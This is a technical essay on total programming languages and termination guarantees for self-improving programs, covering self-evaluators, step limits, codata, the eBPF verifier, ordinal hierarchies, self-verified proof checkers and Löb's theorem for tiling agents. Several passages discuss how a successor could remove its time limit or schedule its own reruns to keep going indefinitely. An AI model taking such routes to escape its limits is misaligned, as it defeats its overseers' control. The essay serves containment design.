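The normalizer takes a pair and returns a new pair with the second part in both positions. For 3 + 5, the code is ("3 + 5", "8") and the normalizer returns ("8", "8"). This is the correct code for 8, because 8 is its own normal form. The tool that quotes the program has to reduce it to normal form beforehand, which is always possible in a strongly normalizing calculus.

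Verkleij calls this normalizer trivial and considers ways to exclude it. One could also require the language to carry out single reduction steps on codes, but the code could include every intermediate term. If the language had to support every order of reduction, the code could include a tree of all possible orders. Verkleij concludes that either the definition is faulty or a self-evaluator is little indication of the strength of the calculus.

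In 2024 Greg Brown wrote that no self-reducers yet existed for strongly normalizing languages. A self-reducer is another name for a normalizer, so this appears to contradict Verkleij, though their definitions differ. Greg Brown's codes all have a single type, and two programs may share a code, while Verkleij allows the type to vary and requires different codes for different programs.

However, these differences do not explain the conflict. One can pack Verkleij's two codes into a single number, and the resulting normalizer also meets Greg Brown's definition. Brown points out in his paper that the identity function is a self-reducer if every program has the code 0, or if a program's code is the Gödel number of its normal form.

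His opening claim is therefore too broad if taken literally. The theorem behind it, Bauer's result on normalizers for System T, covers only Gödel encodings, where a code records the program's text and nothing else. Verkleij's thesis does not contradict the theorem, because a normalizer can exist when the quoting tool has already put the answer into the code.

Verkleij's coding also shows what apply contributes to Ding and Zhang's argument. Packing the two codes into one number makes interp easy to write for well-typed programs, and the quoting tool can mark other programs as errors. But the code of e n has to include the code of its result, so apply would have to run e on n. A designer who reads that a total language contains a self-evaluator should therefore check whether the language can also compute the code of a program applied to a new input. If it cannot, the self-evaluator cannot test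 a successor on inputs that the quoting tool has not already tried.

### A normalizer that computes its result

In 2017, Brown and Palsberg wrote a normalizer that does compute its results from typed codes. To evaluate an application, it evaluates the function part. If that gives a λ-term, it substitutes the argument and evaluates the result.

Types make this harder. Suppose the function part has type A → B. When the normalizer finds a λ-term there, the term's type is known only to be some C → D equal to A → B. Substituting an argument of type A requires establishing that C equals A. F-omega can express that two types are equal, but it cannot derive from this that their parts are equal. Brown and Palsberg therefore added functions that can take types apart.

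They also added recursive types. In the representation Érdi presents, the code of a λ-term contains a function from codes to codes, so the type of codes appears to the left of an arrow in its own definition. Turner's rules forbid this. Érdi shows how to build a general fixed-point operator from the recursive types alone. Type checking is still decidable, but the calculus is not strongly normalizing.

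This normalizer therefore does not help a designer who needs every successor to halt. Ding and Zhang left open whether some form of the diagonal argument also applies to self-evaluators with typed codes.

### What a self-improver gains and still lacks

A self-improver written in F-omega can represent a successor as a typed code, measure it, transform it and run it on any input, and all of these operations halt. The types also guarantee that a successor has the type required where it is used, so a code of type Exp (Int → Int) cannot represent a program that expects a list.

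The self-improver can build new codes from old ones too. Given a code f of type Exp (A → B) and a code a of type Exp A, the term

λm. m (A → B) (f m) (a m)

is the code of the one program applied to the other, in the simple representation. A designer could supply a library of quoted components and let the self-improver combine and test them.

But a self-improver written in F-omega cannot turn the text of an arbitrary successor into a typed code. Suppose F-omega contained a program parse that took the text of any program from numbers to numbers and returned its code. Then unquote(parse c) x would run program c on input x, and the diagonal argument rules out such an evaluator. If successors come from a language model or a file, a tool outside F-omega has to check and quote them.

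The limit also applies when an F-omega program generates the codes. If a program g takes a number n and returns the nth candidate as a code of type Exp (Int → Int), then F-omega can also express q(x) = unquote(g(x)) x + 1. No candidate computes q, for the same reason that Turner's checker accepts no program for D. So no F-omega program can generate code for every function that F-omega can compute.

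The self-improver also cannot recover a code from a function. If it runs a program that returns a new function, it can call that function but cannot read, measure or change it. Programs that build successors should therefore return codes, which the self-improver can unquote and run.

If an outside tool has to quote every successor anyway, it is simpler for the tool to run each successor and report the results. Typed codes are most useful when the tool quotes each component once and the self-improver then builds and tests many candidates from those components.

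## Running successors under a step limit or an outside loop

A total language can contain something close to the evaluator that the diagonal argument rules out. The evaluator needs a third input, a step limit n:

eval(code, input, n) = the program's result if it halts within n steps, and "ran out" otherwise.

An evaluator that simulates at most n steps of a successor's code always halts, even if the code is written in a universal language and loops forever. It can therefore run successors that every termination checker rejects.

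A LOOP program is enough to compute it. The program stores the simulated memory and the current position in the code as a single number S. A routine called `step` finds the current instruction, carries it out and returns the new number, or returns S unchanged if the simulated program has already halted. Each of these operations only looks up or replaces part of a number, so `step` is primitive recursive. The evaluator is then one bounded loop around it:

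```
S = start(code, input)
LOOP N
  S = step(code, S)
END
```

After the loop, the program checks whether S records a finished run. If so, it extracts the result.

In the unbounded search for a whole-number square root, each number tried can count as one step. With input 9 and a limit of 4, the evaluator tries 0, 1, 2 and 3 and returns 3. With a limit of 3, it stops after trying 2 and reports that it ran out of steps. With input 2, it runs out whatever the limit. A self-improver can't determine from that report whether the limit was too small or the program never halts.

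McBride points out in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* that a larger step limit can turn "ran out" into a result but never changes a result. This requires "ran out" to be distinct from every value a program can return. McBride's version returns `yes` with a value if the program finishes and `no` if it runs out. If the evaluator returned 0 when it ran out, a self-improver could not distinguish an unfinished program from one whose answer is 0.

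The diagonal program causes no contradiction under a step limit. Let p(x) = eval(x, x, 1000) + 1, counting "ran out" as 0, and let 666 be the code of p. If the simulation of p on 666 finished within 1000 steps, p(666) would equal p(666) + 1, which is impossible. So the simulation runs out of steps, and p returns 1. This shows only that p takes more than 1000 steps on its own code.

### Why no program can choose the limit

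Greg Brown's argument that no System T program can compute a high enough limit for every term applies to any total language that can express the step-limited evaluator. If the language had a function B such that B(c, x) steps are always enough for program c on input x, then

u(c, x) = eval(c, x, B(c, x))

would be an evaluator for the language written in the language itself, which cannot exist.

For each LOOP program, Meyer and Ritchie's Bounding Theorem gives a step limit that another LOOP program can calculate from the input. But no single LOOP program can calculate a sufficient limit for every LOOP program, because that limit would have to grow with the depth of nested loops as Ackermann's function does.

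If each successor came with its own program b for calculating the limit, the self-improver would receive b as code too, so it would need an evaluator to run b. A simpler solution is to describe the limit with a few numbers. For example, a successor could come with numbers a and k, and the self-improver could allow it a·sᵏ steps on an input of s characters. With a = 1000 and k = 2, the successor gets 2.5 million steps on an input of 50 characters. The self-improver can always calculate this limit, and a successor that exceeds it on a test fails the test. This rule rejects some successors that would have halted later, but probably few that anyone would want to use.

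### A step-limited reducer in System T

Greg Brown's reducer for System T satisfies

r k ⌜e⌝ = ⌜normal form of e⌝ for every k ≥ F(e),

where ⌜e⌝ is the code of the term e and F(e) is the number of reduction steps it needs. The words "for every k ≥ F(e)" exclude a trick. If the equation had to hold only for k = F(e), one could define F(e) as the code of the normal form and let r return k. The limit itself would then supply the answer.

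Brown first tried to write the reducer for Gödel numbers but found this difficult. In his example numbering, 0 has the code 2, the operation of adding one has the code 4, and a term f applied to t has the code

2⁵ · 3^(code of f) · 5^(code of t).

The term for 1 therefore has the code 2⁵ · 3⁴ · 5² = 64,800. The code of the term for 2 already has 45,297 digits.

He instead built lists and trees out of functions. A list is a function that takes a position and returns the element there. A tree consists of a bound on its depth and a table of numbered nodes, each of which stores the numbers of its children. A recursor can process the whole tree with one pass per level. The Idris code that generates the reducer is 75 kibibytes, less than a quarter the size of the System T term.

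Brown is also developing Primrose, a language that has these data types built in and compiles to System T. In 2024 it had a type checker but no interpreter, partly because its data types did not work well with Idris's own requirement that every program terminate.

### What a step limit counts

A limit may apply to the total number of calls or to how deeply they are nested, and these can be very different. McBride uses this definition as an example:

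```
fusc 0     = 0
fusc (n+1) = fusc (fusc n) + 1
```

`fusc` always returns its input, but a structural checker rejects it because its outer recursive call takes the result of another call as its argument. McBride describes his step limit as a supply of petrol, with one unit for each recursive call, but in his definition each unit expands all pending calls at once, so the limit applies to depth. A limit of 30 is enough for `fusc 30`, which makes 2³¹ − 2 recursive calls, or about 2.1 billion. To limit running time, the evaluator has to pass the number of remaining steps from each call to the next.

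CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, uses a step limit for a different purpose. Its developers have proved, in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code behaves as the source program should. To state this theorem, they have to define what every source program does, including the ones that run forever. They use a step limit in that definition because HOL4 allows only total functions.

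In *Functional Big-step Semantics*, Owens, Myreen and colleagues solve this by defining a program's behaviour with an interpreter that has a clock. Their example is a small language with C-like loops. Most of the interpreter's recursive calls are on a smaller piece of the program, such as one of two statements in a sequence, and these calls do not use the clock. The call that starts another pass of a loop is on the same loop again, so it lowers the clock by one. If the clock is at 0, the interpreter returns a time-out instead. Each call therefore either lowers the clock, or leaves it no higher and moves to a smaller piece of the program. The interpreter must always halt, by the same reasoning that shows Ackermann's function is total. In CakeML itself, function applications lower the clock, as Kumar's slides *CakeML* show.

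Owens and colleagues can then define three outcomes:

- a program terminates if the interpreter returns a value for some starting value of the clock;
- it diverges if the interpreter times out for every starting value;
- otherwise it crashes.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a program terminates or diverges, but a theorem can still use the definitions of termination and divergence. The paper proves that a small compiler preserves all three outcomes, so a source program that loops forever compiles to machine code that loops forever. Similarly, a self-improver could prove facts about a successor that may never halt, even though it can run the successor for only a limited number of steps.

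### Time limits in self-improving coding systems

Coding systems that rewrite themselves usually work in ordinary universal languages and limit running time instead of requiring proofs. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, edits its own Python code and tests the new versions on programming benchmarks. Despite its name, it does not require a proof that a change is an improvement. It runs each candidate in a sandbox with a strict time limit.

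A time limit requires no analysis of the candidate's code. It also stops candidates that would halt only after a thousand years, which a proof of termination would not rule out. But it applies only to the runs that someone times. If the square root search is tested only on square numbers, it passes every test and then runs forever on the first non-square input. A proof of termination covers every input before the candidate has run on any of them.

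The limit must therefore stay in force after the handover, and the successor must not be able to remove it. This would be a problem in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, where the new program can overwrite almost all the software. A designer could put the timer in separate hardware or in an operating system that the successor cannot change.

With a limit in seconds, the same candidate may pass on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. Counting simulated steps gives the same result each time, although simulation is slower. Either kind of limit may stop a program in the middle of a task and leave a file half written. It is safer to let the candidate work on a copy of the file and keep the copy only if the candidate finishes.

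### Endless processes as codata

Some successors should not halt at all. A controller or server has to keep responding for as long as requests arrive. Turner describes an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, and uses codata to write such programs in a total language:

```
codata colist a = Conil | a <> colist a

ones = 1 <> ones

fibs    = f 0 1
f a b   = a <> f b (a + b)
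```

A colist is either empty (`Conil`) or an element followed by another colist, and it can continue forever. The stream `ones` repeats 1 forever. For `fibs`, the machine computes `f 0 1`, which gives the element 0 and leaves `f 1 1`. Computing `f 1 1` gives 1 and leaves `f 1 2`, so the stream begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The machine computes each element only when another part of the program needs it.

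A function that produces codata may call itself only behind a constructor such as `<>`. This is called corecursion, and it adds to an output that may be infinite. The call may have any arguments, including larger ones, as with the numbers in `fibs`. Ordinary recursion, which takes apart a finite input, is not allowed over codata, because a function that measured the length of `ones` would never finish.

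The guarantee is now productivity, which Atkey and McBride, in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*, define as producing each piece of the output in finite time, even if there are infinitely many pieces. The definition `x = x` is not productive, and Turner's rule rejects it. A less obvious failure is a function that keeps only the elements that pass a test:

```
keep test (a <> rest) = a <> keep test rest, if test a
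                      = keep test rest,      otherwise
```

Nothing comes before the recursive call in the second line. If no later element passes the test, the program searches forever without producing anything. For example, nobody knows whether odd perfect numbers exist, so nobody knows whether a search for them would ever produce its first element.

Turner found that the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing the primes, fits the rule only with a known bound on the distance from one prime to the next. Such a bound exists because there is always a prime between n and 2n for n greater than 1. When no bound is known, the program can output a marker meaning "nothing yet" for each element it rejects. This makes it productive, although it may output nothing but markers forever.

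### Repeating a total step

Markers of this kind are enough to describe any computation. A Turing machine works by repeating one simple step. It reads the symbol on its tape, looks up what to do in a finite table, writes a symbol, moves one place along the tape and changes its internal state. A total language can express this as a function `step`, with a function `stop` that tests whether the machine has halted. A loop outside the language does the rest:

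```
while not stop(s):
    s = step(s)
```

Neither function contains a loop, but together with the outside loop they can simulate every Turing machine. They can therefore compute every computable function, including Goodstein's function and the evaluator for System F.

McBride also writes the run as codata, using a type that Venanzio Capretta introduced:

```
codata Delay a = Now a | Later (Delay a)

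run s = Now s,                if stop s
      = Later (run (step s)), otherwise
```

Each `Later` appears after a single step, so `run` is productive. `run` describes the whole computation, and something outside the program either continues or stops it after each `Later`. McBride says of such processes that "we have at least promised to obey control-C", the key combination that interrupts a running program.

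The halting guarantee covers each step but not the whole run, which can make the restriction to a total language almost meaningless. If the outside loop runs for as long as `stop` is false, someone can write a `step` function that simulates one step of a universal machine and supply any program as data. The checker accepts `step`, and the complete system can do whatever an unrestricted program can. The designer does gain some control, because the outside loop can inspect the state, count the steps or stop the run between steps. But the wait between these points depends on the step function, and a single step written in LOOP can still take longer than anyone can wait.

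A numeric step limit is often easier to use than `Delay`. Wadler (2018) recalls in a mailing-list message, *Progress + Preservation = Evaluation*, that he considered `Delay` for a textbook evaluator but chose a step count because it was simpler and didn't require him to explain the theory behind codata.

### Recursive calls as requests

Turning a recursive program into a step function by hand is tedious. McBride's method lets the programmer keep the recursion and decide later how to run it. A recursive call becomes a request for a value, and the definition says what to do with the response. For `fusc`, the instructions are:

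1. If the input is 0, answer 0.
2. If the input is n + 1, request the value at n and call the response a.
3. Request the value at a, call the response b, and answer b + 1.

These instructions never call `fusc`, so the termination checker accepts them. The programmer can choose how to handle the requests. With a step limit, the program returns an answer or reports that it ran out of steps. With `Delay`, each request adds one `Later`. If the programmer can prove that the requests end for every input, the result is an ordinary total function, and the compiler can drop the proof from the compiled code. The Idris library module *Data.Recursion.Free*, based on McBride's paper, provides functions for running such definitions for a limited number of steps, or to completion when there is a proof.

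McBride argues that total and partial languages differ only "in what you can promise", not in what you can do with them. Turner lists the loss of Turing completeness as a disadvantage of total programming. McBride is right if something outside the language keeps the program running, but Turner's disadvantage applies to a self-improver written in the total language. It can construct the `Delay` value for any successor and run it for a million steps, but it cannot keep running it for however long the successor takes.

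### eBPF in the Linux kernel

Linux's eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network packets. A program that looped forever there could lock up the computer, so for years a component called the verifier has tested each program for termination before the kernel runs it.

At first, the verifier rejected every program with a backward jump, so no program could contain a loop. Programmers usually had the compiler copy a loop's body once for every pass, which made programs longer and was not always possible. Version 5.3 of the kernel added support for bounded loops in 2019 (Corbet, *A different approach to BPF loops*, 2021). Starovoitov's patch *bpf: introduce bounded loops* (2019) made the verifier simulate every pass of a loop. The simulation uses ranges of possible values instead of particular inputs, so it can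 cover all inputs.

The verifier's simulation has its own step limit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most 1 million instructions, and programs from unprivileged users can contain at most 4096. In an example from eBPF Docs, a loop with up to 100 passes, 20 instructions in its body and a few branches uses a few thousand of the million. One commenter on *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* (2019) worried that the verifier, which is written in C, might itself never halt. The limit prevents that, but it also makes the verifier reject some safe programs because they have too many cases to simulate.

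To reduce this problem, Joanne Koong proposed a kernel function called `bpf_loop`. The program passes it a function and the number of times to repeat it, much as in LOOP, and the repeated function can end the loop early. The kernel counts the repetitions, so the verifier does not need to simulate each pass. In one case that Corbet reports, verification time fell from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

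Sources give different limits on the number of repetitions. eBPFChirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* gives about 8 million, and *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) gives 1 million. The higher figure matches the constant in the kernel's source code, 8 × 1024 × 1024.

Corbet expected the limits on instructions and stack depth to prevent nested loops from running nearly forever. But two nested loops with 8 million passes each run the inner loop's body about 70 trillion times. At a billionth of a second per pass, that takes more than 19 hours. The kernel has a proof that this program halts, but running it would still be disastrous.

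The kernel also accepts loops that fetch items one at a time from certain built-in functions. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier does not prove that these loops end, because the built-in function is known to eventually return an item that ends them. The verifier still checks what the loop body does. The guarantee of termination therefore depends on the kernel's developers having written that function correctly.

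Some readers of Corbet's article asked why the kernel doesn't count instructions as the program runs instead. One suggested that the compiler could add a counter at each backward jump, and another expected the slowdown to be small. Opponents replied that people use eBPF to make kernel operations faster, so even a small slowdown matters. A supporter of the counter conceded that the kernel would still need the verifier for other checks. For a self-improver, a counter is probably worth a small loss of speed even if there is a proof of termination, because a program proved to halt can still run for 19 hours.

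The security company Trail of Bits says in *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) that eBPF is by design not Turing-complete. Isovalent, which develops eBPF software, claims that it is Turing-complete and supports the claim with an eBPF program for Conway's Game of Life. The game updates a grid of cells by fixed rules, and on an unlimited grid it can simulate a Turing machine. Each run of the eBPF program computes one new grid, sets a two-second timer and halts. When the timer goes off, the kernel runs the program again.

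Trail of Bits describes what one run can do, while Isovalent describes what a series of runs can do. Isovalent's program has a finite grid, so, like an ordinary computer, it is universal only if we ignore memory limits. The verifier approves the program because every run halts, but the timer, acting as the outside loop, lets it continue indefinitely.

In this example the program starts the timer itself. A successor that can schedule its own next run, or start another program that does so, can keep going in the same way. If the whole process has to end, only the outside loop should be able to start new runs, and the designer should limit how many it can start.

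## Moving each generation to a stronger language

The diagonal argument shows that no useful total language contains an evaluator for all its own programs, but a stronger total language can contain one. A self-improver could therefore write each successor in a slightly stronger language than its own, since a program in a weak language can write the text of a program in a stronger one. The successor could then compute functions that its predecessor could not, including an evaluator for the predecessor's language. However, no algorithm can extend this sequence of languages to cover every total computable function, and a predecessor may be unable to prove that programs in the new language halt.

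### One more level of loops

LOOP programs show how the step works. Take a program with k instructions and loops nested at most n deep, and let m be its largest input. By the Bounding Theorem, it executes at most as many instructions as we get by applying fₙ to m k times. For a fixed n, a LOOP program can calculate this number and then simulate that many steps:

```
T = M
LOOP K
  T = fₙ(T)
END
LOOP T
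  S = step(code, S)
END
```

Here M and K hold m and k, and the line `T = fₙ(T)` stands for a whole program. Meyer and Ritchie show that a program of depth n can compute fₙ, so the first loop has depth n + 1. The routine `step` needs depth 2, so the second loop has depth 3. If n is at least 2, the evaluator therefore has depth n + 1.

The theorem does not count LOOP and END as instructions, but the simulation uses steps on them. The evaluator can therefore first insert the instruction Z = 0 before every LOOP and END, where Z is an unused register. Each LOOP or END the machine reaches then comes with a counted instruction, so 2T simulated steps are enough for the lengthened program.

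Andrzej Grzegorczyk had proved the same fact in 1953 for classes of functions he defined without programs. In an MIT thesis that surveys this work, Moll reports that each of these classes from the third onwards contains an evaluator for the one-input functions of the class before it. From depth 2 upwards, the classes of functions that LOOP programs compute at each depth are the same as Grzegorczyk's.

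The evaluator is too slow to use in practice. Even for the short subtraction program with inputs of 2, it would have to build a number at least as large as an exponential tower of eight twos before it could start the simulation, and it would have to do so with instructions that each raise the largest number in the registers by at most one. A self-improver that wants to test such a program should use a small step limit instead.

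### What a deeper language can compute

Meyer and Ritchie also prove a converse to the Bounding Theorem. Suppose n is at least 2 and a LOOP program of any depth has a running time of at most fₙ applied some fixed number of times to its largest input. Then one can rewrite the program with loops only n deep. The rewritten program has a flag for each original instruction and puts all the instructions inside one long loop. On each pass, only the instruction whose flag is on takes effect, and it then sets the flag for the next one.

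So if a function needs depth 3, then for any fixed tower 2^(2^(…^x)), however tall, every LOOP program for that function runs for more steps than the tower allows on some inputs. A self-improver that moves from depth 2 to depth 3 gains only functions that take this long to compute on some inputs.

A designer could also add the evaluator to the language as a built-in operation instead of allowing deeper loops. Paul Axt constructed a sequence of classes this way, including an evaluator for each class among the starting functions of the next. According to Moll, Axt's sequence matches Grzegorczyk's, so each new evaluator adds as much power as one more level of loops. But this depends on Axt's choice of evaluator. Moll points out that many others are just as natural and give different sequences.

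Together, these levels make up only LOOP. Successors of depth 3, 4 and 5 can compute f₃, f₄ and f₅ respectively, but no successor of any depth can compute Ackermann's function. A successor has to use a language outside the sequence to compute it.

### Typed calculi and universes

The typed calculi follow the same pattern. If a theory proves that every program in one language halts, it also proves that an evaluator for that language halts on every input. A second language that computes every function the theory proves total can therefore express the evaluator. Second-order arithmetic proves that all System T programs halt, so System F can evaluate System T. Higher-order arithmetic proves the same for System F, so F-omega can evaluate System F.

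System T also has levels within it. If its recursors may return only numbers, it computes the primitive recursive functions. If they may also return functions on numbers, it can compute Ackermann's function and evaluate all LOOP programs. With more complicated types, it can evaluate programs from the levels below.

In Rocq and Lean, the levels are universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. Lean calls its universes of ordinary data types Type 0, Type 1, Type 2 and so on, and each is a member of the next. The numbering avoids the contradiction in Martin-Löf's first theory, where the type of all types belonged to itself. If a program uses only the lower universes, one can use higher ones to prove that it halts and to evaluate it. An evaluator for the whole language would need a universe above all the others, but every program mentions only finitely many. A LOOP program is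 similarly limited by the nesting depth in its text.

Hu and Pientka (2025) describe a working example called McTT, a verified kernel, written in Rocq, for a small version of Martin-Löf's type theory. Rocq is much stronger than this theory, so they could prove in Rocq, without adding an axiom, that every well-typed term has a normal form.

### Levels beyond the finite ones

To continue after infinitely many levels, we can number the levels with ordinals, so that level ω comes just after all the finite ones. An ordinal such as ω + 1 has an immediate predecessor, so its level can add an evaluator for the level below. An ordinal such as ω or ω·2 has no immediate predecessor and is called a limit. The level at a limit can instead add an evaluator that takes a number n and runs programs from the nth level in some sequence that approaches the limit. For ω, the obvious sequence is 0, 1, 2, 3, ...

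Every ordinal below ε₀ is a finite sum of powers of ω, which gives a standard way to choose these sequences. For example, ω² is the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. A parser can check a sum of this kind much as it checks a LOOP program.

Moll reports that the levels below ω together give the primitive recursive functions, and that those below ω^ω give Rózsa Péter's multiply recursive functions, which allow recursion on several arguments at once, as in Ackermann's function. Helmut Schwichtenberg showed that the levels below ε₀ give exactly the functions that Peano arithmetic proves total, which are also the functions of System T. So if each successor uses a higher level than its predecessor, but always one below ε₀, System T already includes every function the successors compute.

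### Names for larger ordinals

Stephen Kleene proposed going further, through all the ordinals that have a computable description. In his system, numbers serve as names for ordinals:

- 1 is the name of 0.
- If y names an ordinal, 2^y names the next one.
- If a program with code e lists names of larger and larger ordinals, 3·5^e names their limit.

The names of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. If e is the code of a program that continues this list forever, 3·5^e is a name for ω. Infinitely many programs produce suitable lists, and each gives ω a different name.

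However, no algorithm can decide which numbers are valid names. For any program p, we can write a program e that lists 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on for as long as a simulation of p runs. Once p has halted, e lists only 0, which is not a name. The number 3·5^e is then a valid name exactly when p never halts, so a test for valid names would solve the halting problem. Kleene allowed only primitive recursive programs for the lists, but e can meet this requirement because it simulates p for a number of steps fixed in advance for each entry.

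Solomon Feferman proved that every total computable function appears in Kleene's hierarchy at some name for ω². Although ω² is a small ordinal, this is not a complete success, because the name itself contains the information about the function. A different name for ω² can give a level without that function, as Axt had already shown.

An even simpler result, which Moll credits to John Myhill and Norman Routledge, shows how an ordering can hide a program. For any total computable function, there is an ordering with the same shape as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that the function has a definition by recursion along it. We can build such an ordering from a program p for the function. Take all pairs (x, t) such that p is still running on input x after t steps. Put pairs with smaller x first and, for the same x, put pairs with larger t first. If p takes three steps on input 0 and two on input 1,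 the ordering starts

(0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0).

A recursion that starts at (1, 0) moves down to (1, 1) and so on, simulating one step of p with each move. A simple program can compare any two pairs. But if p ran forever on some input x, the pairs (x, 0), (x, 1), (x, 2) and so on would descend forever. To know that recursion along this ordering always halts, one still has to know that p always halts.

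Feferman also found that going through more ordinals does not necessarily reach more functions. Some sequences of names reach every total computable function by ω³, although constructing them requires a list of all those functions, which no algorithm can produce. Other sequences go through every ordinal that Kleene's system can name and still miss a function. Moll describes a hierarchy by Leonard Bass and Paul Young that uses all of Kleene's names, yet contains only functions that LOOP programs of depth 3 can compute.

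The diagonal argument gives a simpler limit for a self-improver. Suppose an algorithm chooses the language of every generation, with no help from outside, and each of these languages is total. Another program can then list every generation's programs. Turner's function D for this list is total and computable, but no generation can compute it, so the whole infinite sequence of languages has the same kind of gap as a single one.

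### Which theory the self-improver uses

Before the self-improver hands over to a successor in a stronger language, it must also establish that the language is total. What it can prove depends much more on its axioms than on the language it is written in. A LOOP program can check proofs from set theory, so it could accept a successor in System F after checking a set-theoretic proof that System F is total.

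If the self-improver reasons in Peano arithmetic, it can prove that all LOOP programs halt, and it can do the same for each level below ε₀, but not for System T as a whole. If the designer adds an axiom saying that all System T programs halt, the self-improver still can't prove that all programs halt in the language that matches its new theory.

### Proof checkers verified in their own language

Developers of proof assistants face a similar problem when they use a system to verify its own checker. Rocq's kernel is a type checker of about 18,000 lines, and its developers have found about one critical bug a year. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) presents a new checker for most of Rocq's core language and a proof in Rocq that it accepts exactly the terms the typing rules allow. During this work, the researchers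 found that the official checker rejected something it should have accepted, and Rocq's developers fixed the error.

The proof has to assume strong normalization, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents Rocq from proving this about itself if Rocq is consistent. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the current state of the project, states the assumption as an axiom that every well-typed term is accessible under reduction. The project uses this axiom only to show that the test for whether two terms are equal always halts. That test reduces both terms far enough to compare their outermost parts, then does the same with the smaller parts.

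This is consistent with the earlier proof that a total language with dependent types cannot contain its own type checker. The new checker needs accessibility proofs from the axiom, which has no definition that Rocq could run. To get a working program, the developers translate the checker into OCaml, a universal language, and erase the proofs. The OCaml program always halts if the axiom is true.

Users now have to trust the axiom and about 1,000 lines of typing and reduction rules instead of the much longer kernel. An important gap remains for anyone who relies on the checker to guarantee termination, because as of September 2025 the project represented the termination checker for recursive definitions by an unspecified function with some assumed properties. Tabareau and colleagues list its implementation and justification as work in progress. Dénès found the error with propositional extensionality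 in Rocq's termination checker.

A comparable project for Lean is *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), a Lean checker written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It takes 20% to 50% longer than the official C++ kernel. Verifying it has been difficult, partly because of a mistake in Carneiro's earlier proof that any two types of the same term are equal. That proof assigned a level to each typing argument and assumed that substituting one term into another produced the larger of their two levels, but it can produce their sum. Carneiro now treats the result as a conjecture. His proof that Lean is consistent can avoid this result, but the proof that the checker is correct needs some form of it.

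Carneiro (2026) has since reported, in *Lean4Lean*, correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. He says the work exposed a soundness bug, which has been fixed. In a talk the same year, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), he still listed open problems in the theory. The project cannot simply copy Rocq's axiom, because Abel and Coquand's example shows that some well-typed terms can reduce forever under Lean's treatment of proofs.

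Lean's users also compare independent checkers on a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had five checkers by February 2026, including Lean4Lean (Bailey and Breitner, 2026). A self-improver could require that several such checkers accept each successor. An error in one checker would then be less likely to let a bad successor through, although a mistake in the theory would affect all of them.

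### Löb's theorem

With its axiom, Rocq can prove that the original system, without the axiom, is consistent. It cannot prove the same about proofs that use the axiom. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 describes this limit more generally, and the MetaRocq project includes a formal proof of it. The theorem applies to any theory T that has a decidable set of axioms and includes ordinary arithmetic:

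If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

One might expect a theory to endorse all its own proofs, including proofs of statements it has not settled. The theorem says that it can do so only for statements that it already proves. The reason is short if we accept Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add the axiom "φ is false" to T. The new theory proves that T does not prove φ.
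3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the new theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the new theory is inconsistent. T together with "φ is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

Now consider a self-improver that accepts a successor s only if T proves "s is safe", for some exact definition of safety. Suppose it wants to hand over to a successor that will use the same rule to choose its own successor. To approve it in general, the self-improver would want to prove that for every program q,

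if T proves "q is safe", then q is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every program q is safe, including the harmful ones. So if T proves only true statements about safety, the self-improver cannot prove that its successor's rule is reliable, even though it uses the same rule itself.

### Self-modifying agents that rely on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agents take an action, including building a successor, only after proving that it serves their goal. An agent design "tiles" if an agent can approve successors with the same design, and those successors can do the same.

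One way to avoid Löb's theorem is to have each successor use a weaker theory. T₁ adds to a base theory T₀ the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A self-improver that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten handovers, the current program uses T₀ and can no longer approve a successor in this way.

Starting from an infinite level still allows only finitely many handovers. A theory T_ω that combines all the finite levels can justify trusting proofs in any one of them, but the first successor must use a particular level, such as T₁₀₀₀, which leaves at most a thousand more handovers. The same is true for any starting ordinal, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. This method of justifying handovers therefore requires each generation to use a weaker theory than the last,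 even though its programming language can be stronger.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related approach in the proof assistant HOL4, in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). Their system can infer φ from "HOL proves φ" if one assumes that a very large infinite set exists. With this assumption, they construct a model of HOL inside HOL and show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the inner system lacks the extra assumption.

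The method extends to programs that replace themselves by using an infinite series of such assumptions. Roughly, a proof about a successor contains a variable t for the number of assumptions available. With t + 1 assumptions, the system can trust proofs that need only t. Each handover still uses up one assumption, but the same form of proof works in every generation, and t can start at any finite number. The designer has to accept the whole infinite series from the beginning.

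If the self-improver only needs a guarantee that its successors halt, it can avoid these methods. For example, a fixed parser outside the successors' control could require every generation to be a LOOP program. A single proof in Peano arithmetic that all LOOP programs halt then covers every generation. No successor has to rely on another's proofs, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The same arrangement works for any total language if the self-improver's theory can prove that every program in the language halts. It fails when the language is as strong as the theory, as with System T and Peano arithmetic.

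## Checking behaviour once termination is guaranteed

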